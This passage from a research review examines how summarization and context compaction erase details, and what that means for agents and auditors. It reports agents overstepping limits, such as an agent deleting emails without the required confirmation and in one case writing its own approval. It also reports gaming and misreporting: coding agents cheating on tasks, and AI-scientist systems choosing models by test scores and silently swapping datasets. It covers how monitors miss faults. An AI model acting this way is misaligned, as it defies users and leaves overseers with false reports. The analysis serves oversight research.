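The last column matters most for repeated rewriting. Models in this study broadened conclusions about five to 35 times as often as they narrowed them. If they had done both equally often, the errors of successive passes might partly cancel out. The study covers a single pass, but a second pass that starts from "an effective and safe treatment option" cannot recover the dose or the 26 weeks.

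### Drift toward the expected

Psychologists have studied chains like these in which the participants are people. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) summarizes the theory of *iterated learning*, in which each learner sees only what the previous one produced. The theory predicts that content drifts toward what learners already expected and away from the evidence.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen to the line in the log. Suppose that every summary states when the agent first opened the test data. If its input reports an early look, the model writes "early" 80% of the time and slips into the usual order, "at the end", 20% of the time. If its input reports the usual order, the model mistakenly writes "early" 1% of the time. The chance *p* that the summary reports an early look then changes with each pass:

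$$p_{k+1} = 0.8\,p_k + 0.01\,(1-p_k)$$

| Passes | Log with an early look: summary reports it | Log without one: summary reports it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1% |
| 3 | 52% | 2% |
| 10 | 14% | 4% |
| 20 | 6% | 5% |

Both columns approach 0.01/0.21, or about 5%. This figure depends only on the model's two error rates, so after 20 passes the summary contains almost no information about what the agent did. After three passes the columns still differ clearly, though about half the summaries of a log with an early look would already be wrong.

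Zahn and Chana's model lost constraints in this pattern. The researchers had chosen constraints that differed from common practice, and when one dropped out, the model used the common default without expressing doubt. For a training log, the default is that the agent opens the test data last.

Repeated rewriting also changes how confident a text sounds. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hesitant to absolutely certain, with scores between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 rewriting steps, all ten scored close to 4.4, as hesitant texts became firmer and overconfident ones milder. Strong wording in a record may therefore help a warning less than its author hoped, because the wording tends to weaken.

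### How a detail turns false

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, gave models no reason to shorten anything. They had small open models translate short English texts into another language and back up to 100 times, with instructions to preserve the full meaning. In one chain through Thai, a news item changed as follows:

| Round | What the text reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | A lorry driver gets a fine after slabs fall off his vehicle and write off a car worth £50,000. |
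| 2 | One stone slab falls and damages a car worth up to £50,000. |
| 10 | A bus gets a $50,000 fine after a large rock comes loose from it. |
| 50 | A bus gets $50,000 in compensation after a rock hits it and causes an explosion. |
| 100 | A small car gets the compensation after colliding with the rock. |

The first changes are mild. The destroyed car becomes damaged, and its value becomes an upper limit. By round 10, the 50,000 is the amount of the fine instead of the car's value, and later it becomes compensation. The number remains through all 100 rounds, so a retention test that only searched for it would count it as kept, even though it had described the wrong thing since round 10 or earlier.

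The damage depended heavily on the language. When Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated news articles, factual accuracy fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. In chains that mixed several languages and models, only 5% to 8% of the facts were still correct after ten rounds, and 4% after 100. Accuracy also declined when models rephrased the text in English instead of translating it.

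Some chains were almost stable. With the temperature close to zero, a French chain lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stayed about the same. More detailed instructions also helped, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee's request for accuracy did not. A user can't assume that a careful instruction will work without testing it on the specific model and task.

These models have only seven to nine billion parameters, and translating texts of 100 to 200 words is a different task from summarizing a log. Mohamed and colleagues also note that their texts may lack the rare, specialized information found in some fields. The results are most useful as examples of how errors develop, since a leading model would probably make far fewer errors in three passes.

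Removing a false detail later can be difficult. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) describes an experiment in which models wrote articles based on earlier machine-written ones. Some of the earlier articles reported a false version of an event without endorsing or rejecting it. For 15 facts, the researchers replaced the specific false detail in those articles with a vague reference to the same account. Complete errors still circulated, and in one case the exact venue they had removed reappeared.

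### Adding notes instead of rewriting them

If rewriting damages details, a system could write each note once and leave it unchanged. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose this in *ConCise* for programs that answer a question by searching for documents over several rounds. After each round, the model writes a short conclusion, and the program adds it to the end of a list. In the next round, the model receives the question, the list and the new documents, but none of the old ones.

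Their argument for this uses the data processing inequality. Let *σ_t* be a running summary after round *t*, and let *Z_k* be the facts found in an earlier round *k*. Each version of the summary is made from the previous version and new documents, so for a given question

$$I(\sigma_t; Z_k) \le I(\sigma_{t-1}; Z_k) \le \dots \le I(\sigma_k; Z_k)$$

The information about those facts can stay the same or shrink, but it can't grow. In the append-only list *C_t*, the conclusion *c_k* from round *k* remains word for word, so all the information in it is still there:

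$$I(C_t; c_k) = H(c_k)$$

The first formula holds only if the same facts do not appear again in the material for later rounds. If they do, a running summary can regain what it had lost. The line in the invented log meets this condition because the agent never mentions its early look at the test data again.

However, one formula is about the facts in the documents, and the other is about the model's conclusion. If the conclusion leaves out a fact, the list will be missing it too. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that writing a conclusion can lose information, and they guarantee only that the conclusion doesn't change afterwards. The first formula also permits a running summary that loses nothing, so it doesn't show how large the advantage is.

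For the log, appending would mean keeping all 60 first-pass summaries, so the line would have to survive one pass instead of three. Its chance of surviving would rise from 12.5% to 50% with *r* = 0.5, and from 73% to 90% with *r* = 0.9. But the auditor would have to read 60,000 tokens instead of 1,000. If the 60 summaries had to fit into 1,000 tokens together, each would get about 17, which is too few for the line because it needs 25.

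Yan and colleagues tested the method on questions that require combining facts from several documents. They used GPT-5, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek V3.2, with at most four rounds. In the fourth round, the input was on average 65% smaller with the list than with the full history. Accuracy improved in five of 12 configurations and fell or stayed the same in the other seven. The researchers did not test a running summary, so the experiment provides little evidence about the advantage that the formulas are meant to explain.

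It does show what can go wrong with permanent notes. The model tended to lose numbers, timestamps and lists when it wrote its conclusions, and wrong conclusions stayed in its notes permanently. In one example, the model had to find out which of two film directors died earlier. It noted in the first round that it could not tell, repeated this in the next two, and ended with the wrong answer. When it had the full history, it answered correctly.

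Leaving notes alone is sometimes worse than rewriting them. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent with a text memory ended with 76% recall when it regularly rewrote the memory and 14% when it never did. The experiment used only three histories, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Rewriting can't add information about the past, but it may preserve access to information that an agent would otherwise fail to find or have to discard.

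### Why smoothing is hard to notice

An auditor who suspects a gap can ask about it. Zahn and Chana compressed 2,000 drug measurements into a short summary and asked the model about 20 of them. In 12 cases the model responded that it did not have the information, and none of its answers were wrong. If a summary omitted how the agent compared its models, an auditor who asked about the comparison would get a similar warning. The smoothed summary contains an answer, "on held-out data", so the auditor may move on to the next question.

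Ghafouri and Ferrara tested how readers react, with about 200 people for each kind of text. Readers of the relayed library article answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for readers of the original, and rated it as less informative. But readers found the relayed sweetener texts more credible than the originals, and thought their level of confidence was more appropriate, whether the original had been hesitant or certain. Readers did notice when a text about the campus speaker no longer represented both sides of the debate well, which suggests that people can notice lost balance and still miss a lost qualification.

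General statements also sound stronger to some readers than to others. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees. Laypeople rated unqualified statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" as more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. This could make smoothing worse with each pass, because a model that accepts a general statement as written may not check for a missing qualification.

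A model that merges summaries usually can't open the log, as a human reader could, so it can only check whether the summaries agree with each other. If the first pass omitted the line, the model has nothing to compare. If the first pass made the line vaguer, "held-out data" is consistent with everything in the other summaries about validation. The fabricated version fits even better, because the summary of the last runs reports that the agent measured its final score on the test data.

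Nine neighbouring summaries describe comparisons on the validation set, and one accurately says that the agent used the test split. A model merging these ten summaries might smooth over the conflict, as some models did with the film reviews that Aghaebe and colleagues used. It could reasonably take the mention of the test split for a mistake and change it to "validation set".

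## Context compaction and memory in working agents

A model that changes "test split" to "validation set" when merging summaries misleads whoever reads the result. An agent that compacts its context reads its own summary and uses it to continue the task and write its final report. A lost detail can therefore change what the agent does as well as what an auditor learns.

### How a coding agent compacts

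Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode run inside a *scaffold*, the program that passes messages and tool results to the model. Most scaffolds trigger compaction when the context window is 90% to 95% full, as Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. The scaffold asks the model to summarize the work so far, then starts a new context with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the summary and an instruction to continue. The next compaction condenses that summary along with the newer work.

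Scaffolds differ in what they keep word for word. Some preserve the latest exchanges or the user's original request, but in the OpenCode setup that Salle and colleagues tested, the summary replaces the request too. Some scaffolds also replace old tool results with a placeholder. In saved coding sessions from the same study, the log still contained the messages from before each compaction.

Suppose the agent in the invented training log has a window of 200,000 tokens, compacts at 180,000 and writes summaries of 5,000. It will compact when the log reaches 180,000 tokens, 355,000 and 530,000. The line about the test split is in the 23rd run, which covers tokens 330,000 to 345,000, so the summaries written at 355,000 and 530,000 both have to include it. The model sees the original line only when it writes the first of these. If either summary omits the line, the agent will choose its best model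 and report the accuracy from a context that doesn't mention the early look at the test data. An auditor could still find the line in the stored log, but asking the agent about it would no longer help.

### What compactors are told and trained to keep

Compaction prompts are mainly designed to help the agent continue its task. Anthropic's prompt tells the model to write down anything helpful for further progress, including the current state, next steps and lessons learned. The prompt from Pi, the software that the personal assistant OpenClaw uses for compaction, has headings for the goal, the user's constraints and preferences, progress, decisions, next steps and critical context. OpenCode's prompt covers similar topics. None of the three prompts mentions irregularities or events that might cast doubt on a result.

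These prompts do cover one part of the line from the 23rd run, the plan to choose the best model after run 40. A summarizer could keep that plan as a next step and drop the first half of the line, because the agent can finish the job without knowing that it has already loaded the test data.

Developers can also train models to compact. The usual method is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it fails. As Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026) explain in *RECAP*, this reward is only an indirect signal of a summary's quality, because many later actions and perhaps further compactions also affect the outcome. A careful summary gets 0 if an unrelated mistake later causes the agent to fail, and a summary with a serious omission gets 1 if the agent succeeds anyway.

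Their method adds a more direct signal. For each token the agent writes after a compaction, the program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible next tokens given the compacted context (*p*) with those it would assign given the full history (*q*):

$$D = \sum_{a} p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The sum runs over all possible next tokens *a*. *D* is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Suppose an agent can only ask for permission or delete a file. If it would ask 99% of the time with the full history but only 60% after compaction, *D* is about 1.2 with natural logarithms. The program adds up the values of *D* until the next compaction and gives the summary a higher reward the smaller the total is. The same comparison trains the agent to act after compaction as it would have with the full history.

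Jiang and colleagues tested this on a model with 4 billion parameters and a working context of 32,000 tokens. Accuracy rose from 58.2% with training on task success alone to 62.8% on web research questions, and from 46.8% to 51.1% on software repairs. Research accuracy improved even though the summaries in that task became 38% shorter on average.

This training would preserve a user's order to ask before deleting, provided the agent had a chance to delete something before the next compaction. It would be less likely to preserve the line about the test split. If the agent would set up run 24 the same way with or without that line, *D* is close to zero whether or not the summary includes it, so including it earns no reward.

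### Deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her emails even though she had told it to confirm before acting. The agent had reportedly just compacted its context because her inbox was so large. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which was prompted by the incident, studies *side constraints*, which are instructions about how an agent should carry out a task. They apply until the user withdraws them or they no longer fit the situation.

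The researchers first recreated the incident with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and an inbox of 460 emails. The user asked the agent to go through the inbox and suggest what to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". After 100,000 tokens, the model summarized the context to compact it, using Pi's prompt. The researchers generated 20 summaries and continued from each with five neutral messages, such as "Keep going", for a total of 100 sessions. None of the messages gave permission to delete anything.

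The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries omitted the constraint (37%) and two of the 25 whose summaries included it (8%). The difference is large, though the 25 sessions came from only five summaries.

Repeating the constraint in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In one of these sessions, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. Keeping an instruction in the context helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

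### How many constraints survive

Wang and colleagues built a larger test, ConPact, by writing 15 constraints and inserting them one at a time into long histories. The constraints included "Don't open or read any file in the confidential folder" and a rule to give measurements in metric units. There were 50 histories each of chat, tool use and online research, mostly about 100,000 tokens long. By default, the constraint was in the first user message and began with "For the rest of this session". A language model then judged whether a reader could recover the constraint from the compacted context. It agreed with a human annotator in all 50 cases that both checked.

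| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less important tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
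| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The 24 figures average 17%, which is also the average retention the study reports. This average depends heavily on what the table includes. It would be about 6% without GPT-5.4-mini and about 23% without the two methods that don't write summaries.

GPT-5.4-mini was the only proprietary model in this comparison, and its histories were longer, at 220,000 tokens. With the same prompt, it kept 98% of constraints in research histories and 6.7% in chats. A research history contains one or two user messages, so an instruction there stands out. The researchers made each 100,000-token chat by joining about 128 separate conversations, and a summarizer could easily treat an instruction from the first one as no longer relevant. The chat results may therefore exaggerate the problem for single-task sessions.

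Lack of space can't explain these losses. A single constraint takes only a sentence, and the language models' summaries of 100,000-token histories averaged between about 350 and 860 tokens. By contrast, the 15,000 web addresses in the experiment by Tirmazi and colleagues could not have fitted into a short summary.

Wang and colleagues also measured whether a model obeyed the constraints, using multiple-choice questions with one compliant option. With no constraint in its context, gpt-oss-120b chose that option about half the time. This rose to 59% to 71% when the constraint was at the start of the full history, and to at least 93.5% when it came after a summary, immediately before the question. An agent can evidently overlook an old instruction even when its history hasn't been compacted, which fits earlier findings on long contexts.

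Inserted constraints may be easier to lose than real ones, since they are often unrelated to the task. The researchers therefore collected 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, which describe bugs or request changes in software, and compacted the logs of agents that had worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, because agents sometimes repeated a constraint as they worked. The agent in the invented training log, however, never repeats the line about the test split.

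### Length, position, repetition and wording

Retention fell as the history grew. It reached about 90% in tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens, while the best open model kept 36% at 100,000 tokens. Summaries stayed about the same length, so longer histories were compressed much more heavily. Compacting earlier could preserve more each time but would require compacting more often, and Wang and colleagues did not test which effect is stronger over a complete session.

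Constraints near the end of the history survived more often. The table gives the figures for gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt in the tool-use histories.

| Place of the constraint | 50,000-token history | 100,000-token history |
|---|---|---|
| First user message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle user message | 70% | 57% |
| Last user message | 81% | 80% |

The researchers attribute this to each message's distance from the request to summarize, which comes after the history. Halving the history brings the first message much closer to that request but hardly moves the last one, and only the last message's retention stayed the same.

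The line about the test split would start in a fairly good position, 10,000 to 25,000 tokens before the end of the context. But if the summary keeps it, the scaffold puts that summary at the start of the next context, with 175,000 tokens of new work after it. The line would then be in the worst position for the next compaction, unless the model gives special weight to an existing summary.

Repeating a constraint helped, but most of the gain came from the first ten mentions, with little after about 30. Emphasis also had a limited effect. In the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt kept 9.1% of constraints with neutral wording and 22.0% when they began with "This is an important constraint". Adding "For the rest of this session" raised this only to 24.1%.

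On average, the methods kept preferences more often than rules about process, such as always searching the web before answering. Such rules can be easy to leave out of a description of the work, since the work may look much the same whether or not the agent followed them.

Another remedy is to ask the summarizer directly for constraints. Wang and colleagues added an instruction to Anthropic's prompt to preserve every lasting constraint and state it explicitly. In chats, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3, but more than 60% of constraints were still lost with each model.

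### A separate list

Storing constraints separately from the summary produced much better results. A small model checks each user message for lasting instructions as it arrives. The model also receives the agent's previous message, to help it interpret phrases such as "do that going forward", and the existing list of constraints, so that it doesn't add duplicates. The program saves each new constraint to this list, which later summaries can't rewrite, and attaches the full list to the context after every compaction.

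This raised retention to 93.7% for tool use, 95.1% for research and 90.3% for chat. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%, close to the level the models reached when the researchers supplied the constraint themselves. Processing a 100,000-token history took no more than 13 seconds. Retention doesn't measure how many unnecessary entries such a list collects, but a few extra lines would do little harm when the instructions are short.

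The method works partly because it separates finding items from compressing the history. The small model checks one message at a time for a single kind of item and doesn't have to compare that item's importance with the rest of the history.

Like a low-salience anomaly, a side constraint can be a single sentence that the agent doesn't need in order to continue but that may matter greatly later. However, a constraint is an instruction that someone wrote for the agent to remember, whereas an anomaly is an event that nobody may have recognized as important. The 17% is therefore not an estimate of how often anomalies survive. They might survive less often because nothing marks them as worth keeping, or some might survive more often because they relate more closely to the task than an inserted rule about metric units.

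The list would miss the line about the test split, because it draws only on user messages and that line is in the agent's own log. A similar program could read the agent's messages and tool results, but it would have to process far more text and would need a description of what counts as an anomaly.

### Does compaction harm the task?

Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about how much compaction affects an agent's work. *CompAct-Bench* reported the scores given earlier, 46.0% to 68.5% after compaction to a tenth of the length, on tasks that the agent had solved in all three of its initial attempts. Salle and colleagues found that two leading models' scores on long projects barely changed when the models compacted more often.

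In *CompAct-Bench*, a model compacts the history of a successful attempt after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps. The original instruction stays in the context word for word. The same agent then continues with only as many actions as the successful attempt had left. Across the 12 models that wrote summaries, the average success rate was 56.7%. Compaction may not have caused all the failures, because an agent with the full history could also need more steps than it was allowed on a second try.

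The tasks were mostly web searches and software repairs, and the timing of compaction affected the two differently. For the repairs, the researchers also tested the agent without any summary, starting either from the files as they stood at compaction or from the original files.

| Progress at compaction | Web search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, current files but no summary | Coding, original files and no summary |
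|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

A coding agent's progress is largely in its files, so it can recover some of what the summary omits by reading them. Three-quarters of the way through a task, the current files alone were enough for success in 71.9% of cases. A web-search agent's findings exist only in its context, and more of them are at risk in later compactions.

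Salle and colleagues gave agents longer projects with files to work on: reproducing research papers, rebuilding command-line programs and training small language models. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and about twice at the highest, while Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about five times at the lowest and less than once at the highest. Neither model's scores changed measurably on the papers or the programs, and the results on model training varied too much to support a conclusion.

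The older GPT-5.3-Codex was less robust. On research papers it scored about 0.60 with compaction thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more, but 0.38 at 160,000, where it compacted most often. On the programming tasks it scored about the same at every threshold. The study covers only three papers and two programs, usually with two runs per setting, so it could have missed small effects.

The results of the two studies are compatible. Salle and colleagues compared more compaction with less, on projects where the agent could reread its files and had hours to finish. *CompAct-Bench* tests whether an agent can continue from a short summary with few steps to spare, and over a third of its tasks leave no files to consult. A coding agent that loses ten minutes because it forgot why it edited a file can carry on in the first study, but the same delay can use up its remaining actions in the second.

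In *CompAct-Bench*, failed runs whose summaries had a critical omission repeated completed work more often, by 18.2 percentage points, than failed runs without one. Other summaries treated an unconfirmed hypothesis as established, a form of smoothing. This error appeared in 56.7% of the failures where the agent stopped early, compared with 46.0% of those where it ran out of actions, perhaps because an agent has little reason to keep checking a hypothesis it takes as established.

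### Good scores with missing rules

The programming tasks in Salle and colleagues' study came with three rules against cheating: the agent had to write original code, could not copy the existing program and could not use the internet. The rules were in the user's first message, which the summary replaced, so the agent retained them only if the summary restated them. OpenCode's summarizing prompt includes an explicit request for "constraints, or preferences that should persist".

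The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the average rose to 1.93 by the tenth compaction and 2.65 by the 30th. Part of this rise may come from the mix of models, since Claude Opus 4.6 omitted the fewest rules and compacted less often than the others. Over all compactions, it omitted an average of 0.51 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Yet none of the three models' scores on these tasks changed much with the compaction threshold.

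A missing rule doesn't necessarily lower an agent's score, because the agent can rebuild a program without remembering that it must not copy one. Forgetting the rule could even raise the score. In these runs, however, the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they started. Salle and colleagues point out that the cheating may instead explain the missing rules, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it.

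Task success also wouldn't show whether the summary kept the line in the invented log. After compaction, the agent can train the remaining models, pick the one with the highest test score and report almost 83% accuracy. A benchmark that rewards high accuracy would count this as a success, so an auditor can't use the success as evidence that the summary kept everything relevant.

The same researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions between people and Claude Code. Users had given 269 constraints, and the next compaction summary preserved 81% of them (75.5% when a second model acted as judge), far more than in ConPact. Much of the gap is probably because these constraints still applied to the current task and because the models and summaries were different.

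Summaries dropped 6.2% of requirements about what to build, 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of limits on what the agent could change or do. Requirements about what to build often leave traces in the code, but if a user says to leave a file alone and the agent obeys, the file looks the same as if the user had never given the instruction.

### Memory over 50 sessions

Some agents, such as assistants that talk to the same person for months, keep a memory that lasts beyond a single task. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* presents AgingBench, which tests ten memory systems on simulated conversations lasting 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens. All the facts to remember appear in the first eight sessions. Later sessions contain similar facts about other people, along with ordinary conversation. The benchmark's *compression loss* is the share of the original facts missing from memory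 after session 50.

The table shows this loss for a store of raw text and for the three systems that place their entire memory in the model's context. The same model writes the memory and answers questions from it.

| Memory system | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6-luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text with a search function | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Notes that the model adds, edits and deletes | 76% | 9% | 17% | 1% |
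| Summary rewritten after every session | 88% | 56% | 22% | 60% |
| Latest session in full, older ones in a summary | 88% | 97% | 30% | 88% |

The other six systems search stored text or extracted notes, and they lost 0% to 24%. The systems that rewrite a summary lost 56% to 97% with three of the four models. Their summaries were limited to 2% of the history's length, and their prompt required them to preserve every name, number and date that the user mentioned. This may be impossible within the limit, in which case the model has to select which details to drop.

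Rewriting did not always cause heavy losses. GPT-6-luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 lost few facts when they could edit individual notes. These notes have no fixed length limit, and the model can leave any of them unchanged. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost fewer facts from its summaries than the newer Haiku 5.5 did, though the study doesn't establish why. But Haiku 4.5 became much worse at answering questions about facts that were still in its summaries.

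A memory's losses can also change when a developer updates the model that writes it. In one test, researchers replaced that model after session 30. When Haiku 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5 in the system that keeps the latest session in full, the share of early facts still in memory at the end was 64 percentage points lower than without the change.

Storing raw text preserves every fact, but an agent still has to find the ones it needs. When GPT-6-luna searched the stored text, its accuracy on early facts fell by 37 percentage points between sessions 8 and 50, to 62%, even though every fact was still there. Similar statements about other people displaced the right one in the search results, and the model rarely replied that it didn't know. At this length, the same model answered 87% of these questions correctly from its own notes and 94% with the full history in its context. GPT-4o-mini answered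 only 8% correctly with the full history.

### How a skincare brand dropped out of memory

The skincare brand mentioned earlier, which a length limit cut from the end of a summary, is VelvetEssence. The user mentions being loyal to it in session 4 and never mentions it again. The researchers followed this fact through two of the memory systems. GPT-6-luna rewrites its summary after every session. If the summary is too long, the model gets one chance to shorten it, and the program then cuts anything still over the limit from the end.

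| After session | Length of summary | Position of the brand | Answer when asked for the brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 340 words | Word 136 | VelvetEssence |
| 30 | 1,255 words | Word 1,164 | VelvetEssence |
| 35 | 1,470 words | Missing | Not specified |
| 45 | 1,776 words | Missing | PrismAura, a different brand |
| 50 | 1,943 words | Missing | No information |

Every rewrite between sessions 31 and 35 was too long, and the program removed 159 to 630 words from each. The summary after session 35 was longer than the one that still contained the brand. The program cut by position, so it would also have removed anything else near the end.

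GPT-4o-mini, which kept notes on the same conversations, lost the brand in a different way. It first recorded VelvetEssence as the user's preferred store. By session 12 it was answering the question with MoonAura, a brand the user's neighbour liked, because that was the only note mentioning cosmetics. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five. From session 40 onward, the model consistently answered with the favourite brand of the user's former roommate.

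In another example, the memory system Mem0 lost the connection between a user's budget app and its bank. The user's app, PennyTrack, worked with ZephyrBank, while a friend's app worked with StarlingBank. Mem0 recorded that the user had a budget app called PennyTrack and had asked where ZephyrBank was based, but not that the two worked together. When asked which bank the user's app worked with, the model answered StarlingBank.

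## Auditing a record through its summaries

A user can correct an agent's memory when it links a budget app to the wrong bank, but an auditor usually wasn't present for the work and knows only what the available text contains. That text is often the agent's own report, and research on automated science gives an idea of how much such reports conceal.

### Four flaws in automated research

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Such a system takes a research question, runs experiments and writes a paper about them. The paper is in effect a summary of the project's logs and code. The researchers looked for four flaws:

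- *Inappropriate benchmark selection* means choosing easy datasets that make a method look good.
- *Data leakage* means letting test data influence training.
- *Metric misuse* means reporting the most flattering measures instead of the most suitable ones.
- *Post-hoc selection bias* means trying several methods and reporting whichever scores best on the test data.

The line from the 23rd run is evidence of the last flaw. To test for it, the researchers took sets of five experiments, reversed their test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score, and had each system choose the best experiment. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that experiment with the original scores, but picked it in 49% of 200 trials with the reversed ones. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems were evidently using test scores to choose.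 They also sometimes replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data they had generated, and did not mention this in the paper.

The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Flash check 200 projects for each flaw. Half of the projects had the flaw. The model received either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Flaw | Paper alone: flaws found | Paper alone: false alarms | With logs and code: flaws found | With logs and code: false alarms |
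|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

Overall accuracy was 51% with the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74% with the logs and code. The F1 score rose from 0.48 to 0.75.

Part of this contrast may come from the study's design. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the real projects, so the researchers inserted them by hand. For leakage, they describe changing the code and logs but not the paper, so the paper may have contained no evidence of it. Even with the full record, the model missed a third of the cases of post-hoc selection. A newer model would probably do better with the logs, but it could not find a flaw that doesn't affect the text it reads.

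### Flaws that leave the text unchanged

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) gives a formal version of this point. Let *V* be the part of a record that a judge sees. If a fault leaves *V* exactly as it would have been without the fault, the judge has the same chance of raising an alarm either way:

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid V_{\text{faulty}}) - P(\text{alarm} \mid V_{\text{clean}}) = 0$$

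When a summary omits the anomaly, the judge may still flag the faulty record, but only as often as it would flag a clean one. A high detection rate can therefore mean little unless it is compared with the rate at which the judge flags clean records.

*trajectory-judge* (2026) planted faults in agents' runs and paired each faulty run with the clean original. A judge that read only the user's request and the agent's final reply flagged 105 of the faults that had spoiled the outcome, or 84%. But 55 of those 105 faults had not changed the reply, and the judge flagged the clean originals of those runs just as often. When the researchers subtracted the flags on clean runs, the 84% fell to 39 percentage points. A judge told to check every step caught all the faults that left the reply unchanged and flagged none of 100 clean runs. The study used two small models and a single test environment.

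Agents leave most of their actions out of their reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the final message with the log in 5,115 real coding sessions. The messages referred to about one in eleven of the agent's actions. A model that read only the message could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, even though it only had to name types of action, such as reading a file or running a command. Most of the missing actions were probably routine, and few users would want to read about them. But the two figures were no different in sessions that people later had to correct, so a developer can't use the completeness of the message to tell which sessions need checking.

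### Anthropic's two-stage summaries

Summaries are more useful to an auditor when someone designs them for auditing. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described how Anthropic watches for misuse of a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. The company expected spam and fraud, but it also wanted to find kinds of misuse that it hadn't thought of. Its method has three steps:

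1. A model summarizes each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens. The summary has a fixed structure that covers the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the language used.
2. A model reads up to several hundred of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern of use. The report analyses possible harms, assigns a level of harm and cites representative interactions.
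3. A human reviewer reads the reports that the system selects. If a report seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and also a random sample of others.

This is a summary tree with two levels, but the summarizer's prompt specifies what the reader is looking for. It describes levels of harm, with examples, and includes an instruction to flag clearly harmful behaviour that the examples don't cover. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which nobody had listed, so a summarizer can keep something its designers did not foresee. But almost any reader would find such a purchase alarming, whereas the line about the test split looks like routine work.

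Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. The sample included real use and attacks the company had staged. The staff graded each summary's accuracy and completeness on a four-point scale and counted the top two grades, "Yes" and "Mostly", as sufficient. By this standard, 96% of the summaries were accurate enough for judging harm and 98% were complete enough. These percentages do not cover usage reports, which are harder to grade because they involve more inference, but the reviewers found the reports highly reliable in practice.

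Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found a benefit in an outside test, *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. They had agents attempt 52 harmful tasks, such as disabling a firewall or stealing passwords, while a second model monitored them. Monitors that read the agent's actions and reasoning typically caught 65% to 85% of these tasks. The two-stage method improved detection by up to 13%, and it helped the newer of two Claude models more. However, the score counts only harmful tasks, so a monitor that flagged everything would get 100%. The agents also had at most 15 steps by default, and because the whole task was harmful, a monitor could miss several steps of an attempt to steal passwords and still recognize it from the others.

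### Patterns across many interactions

Sumers and colleagues wanted a second stage because some harms can't be seen in any single interaction. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website, but one who has Claude click on advertisements all day may be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

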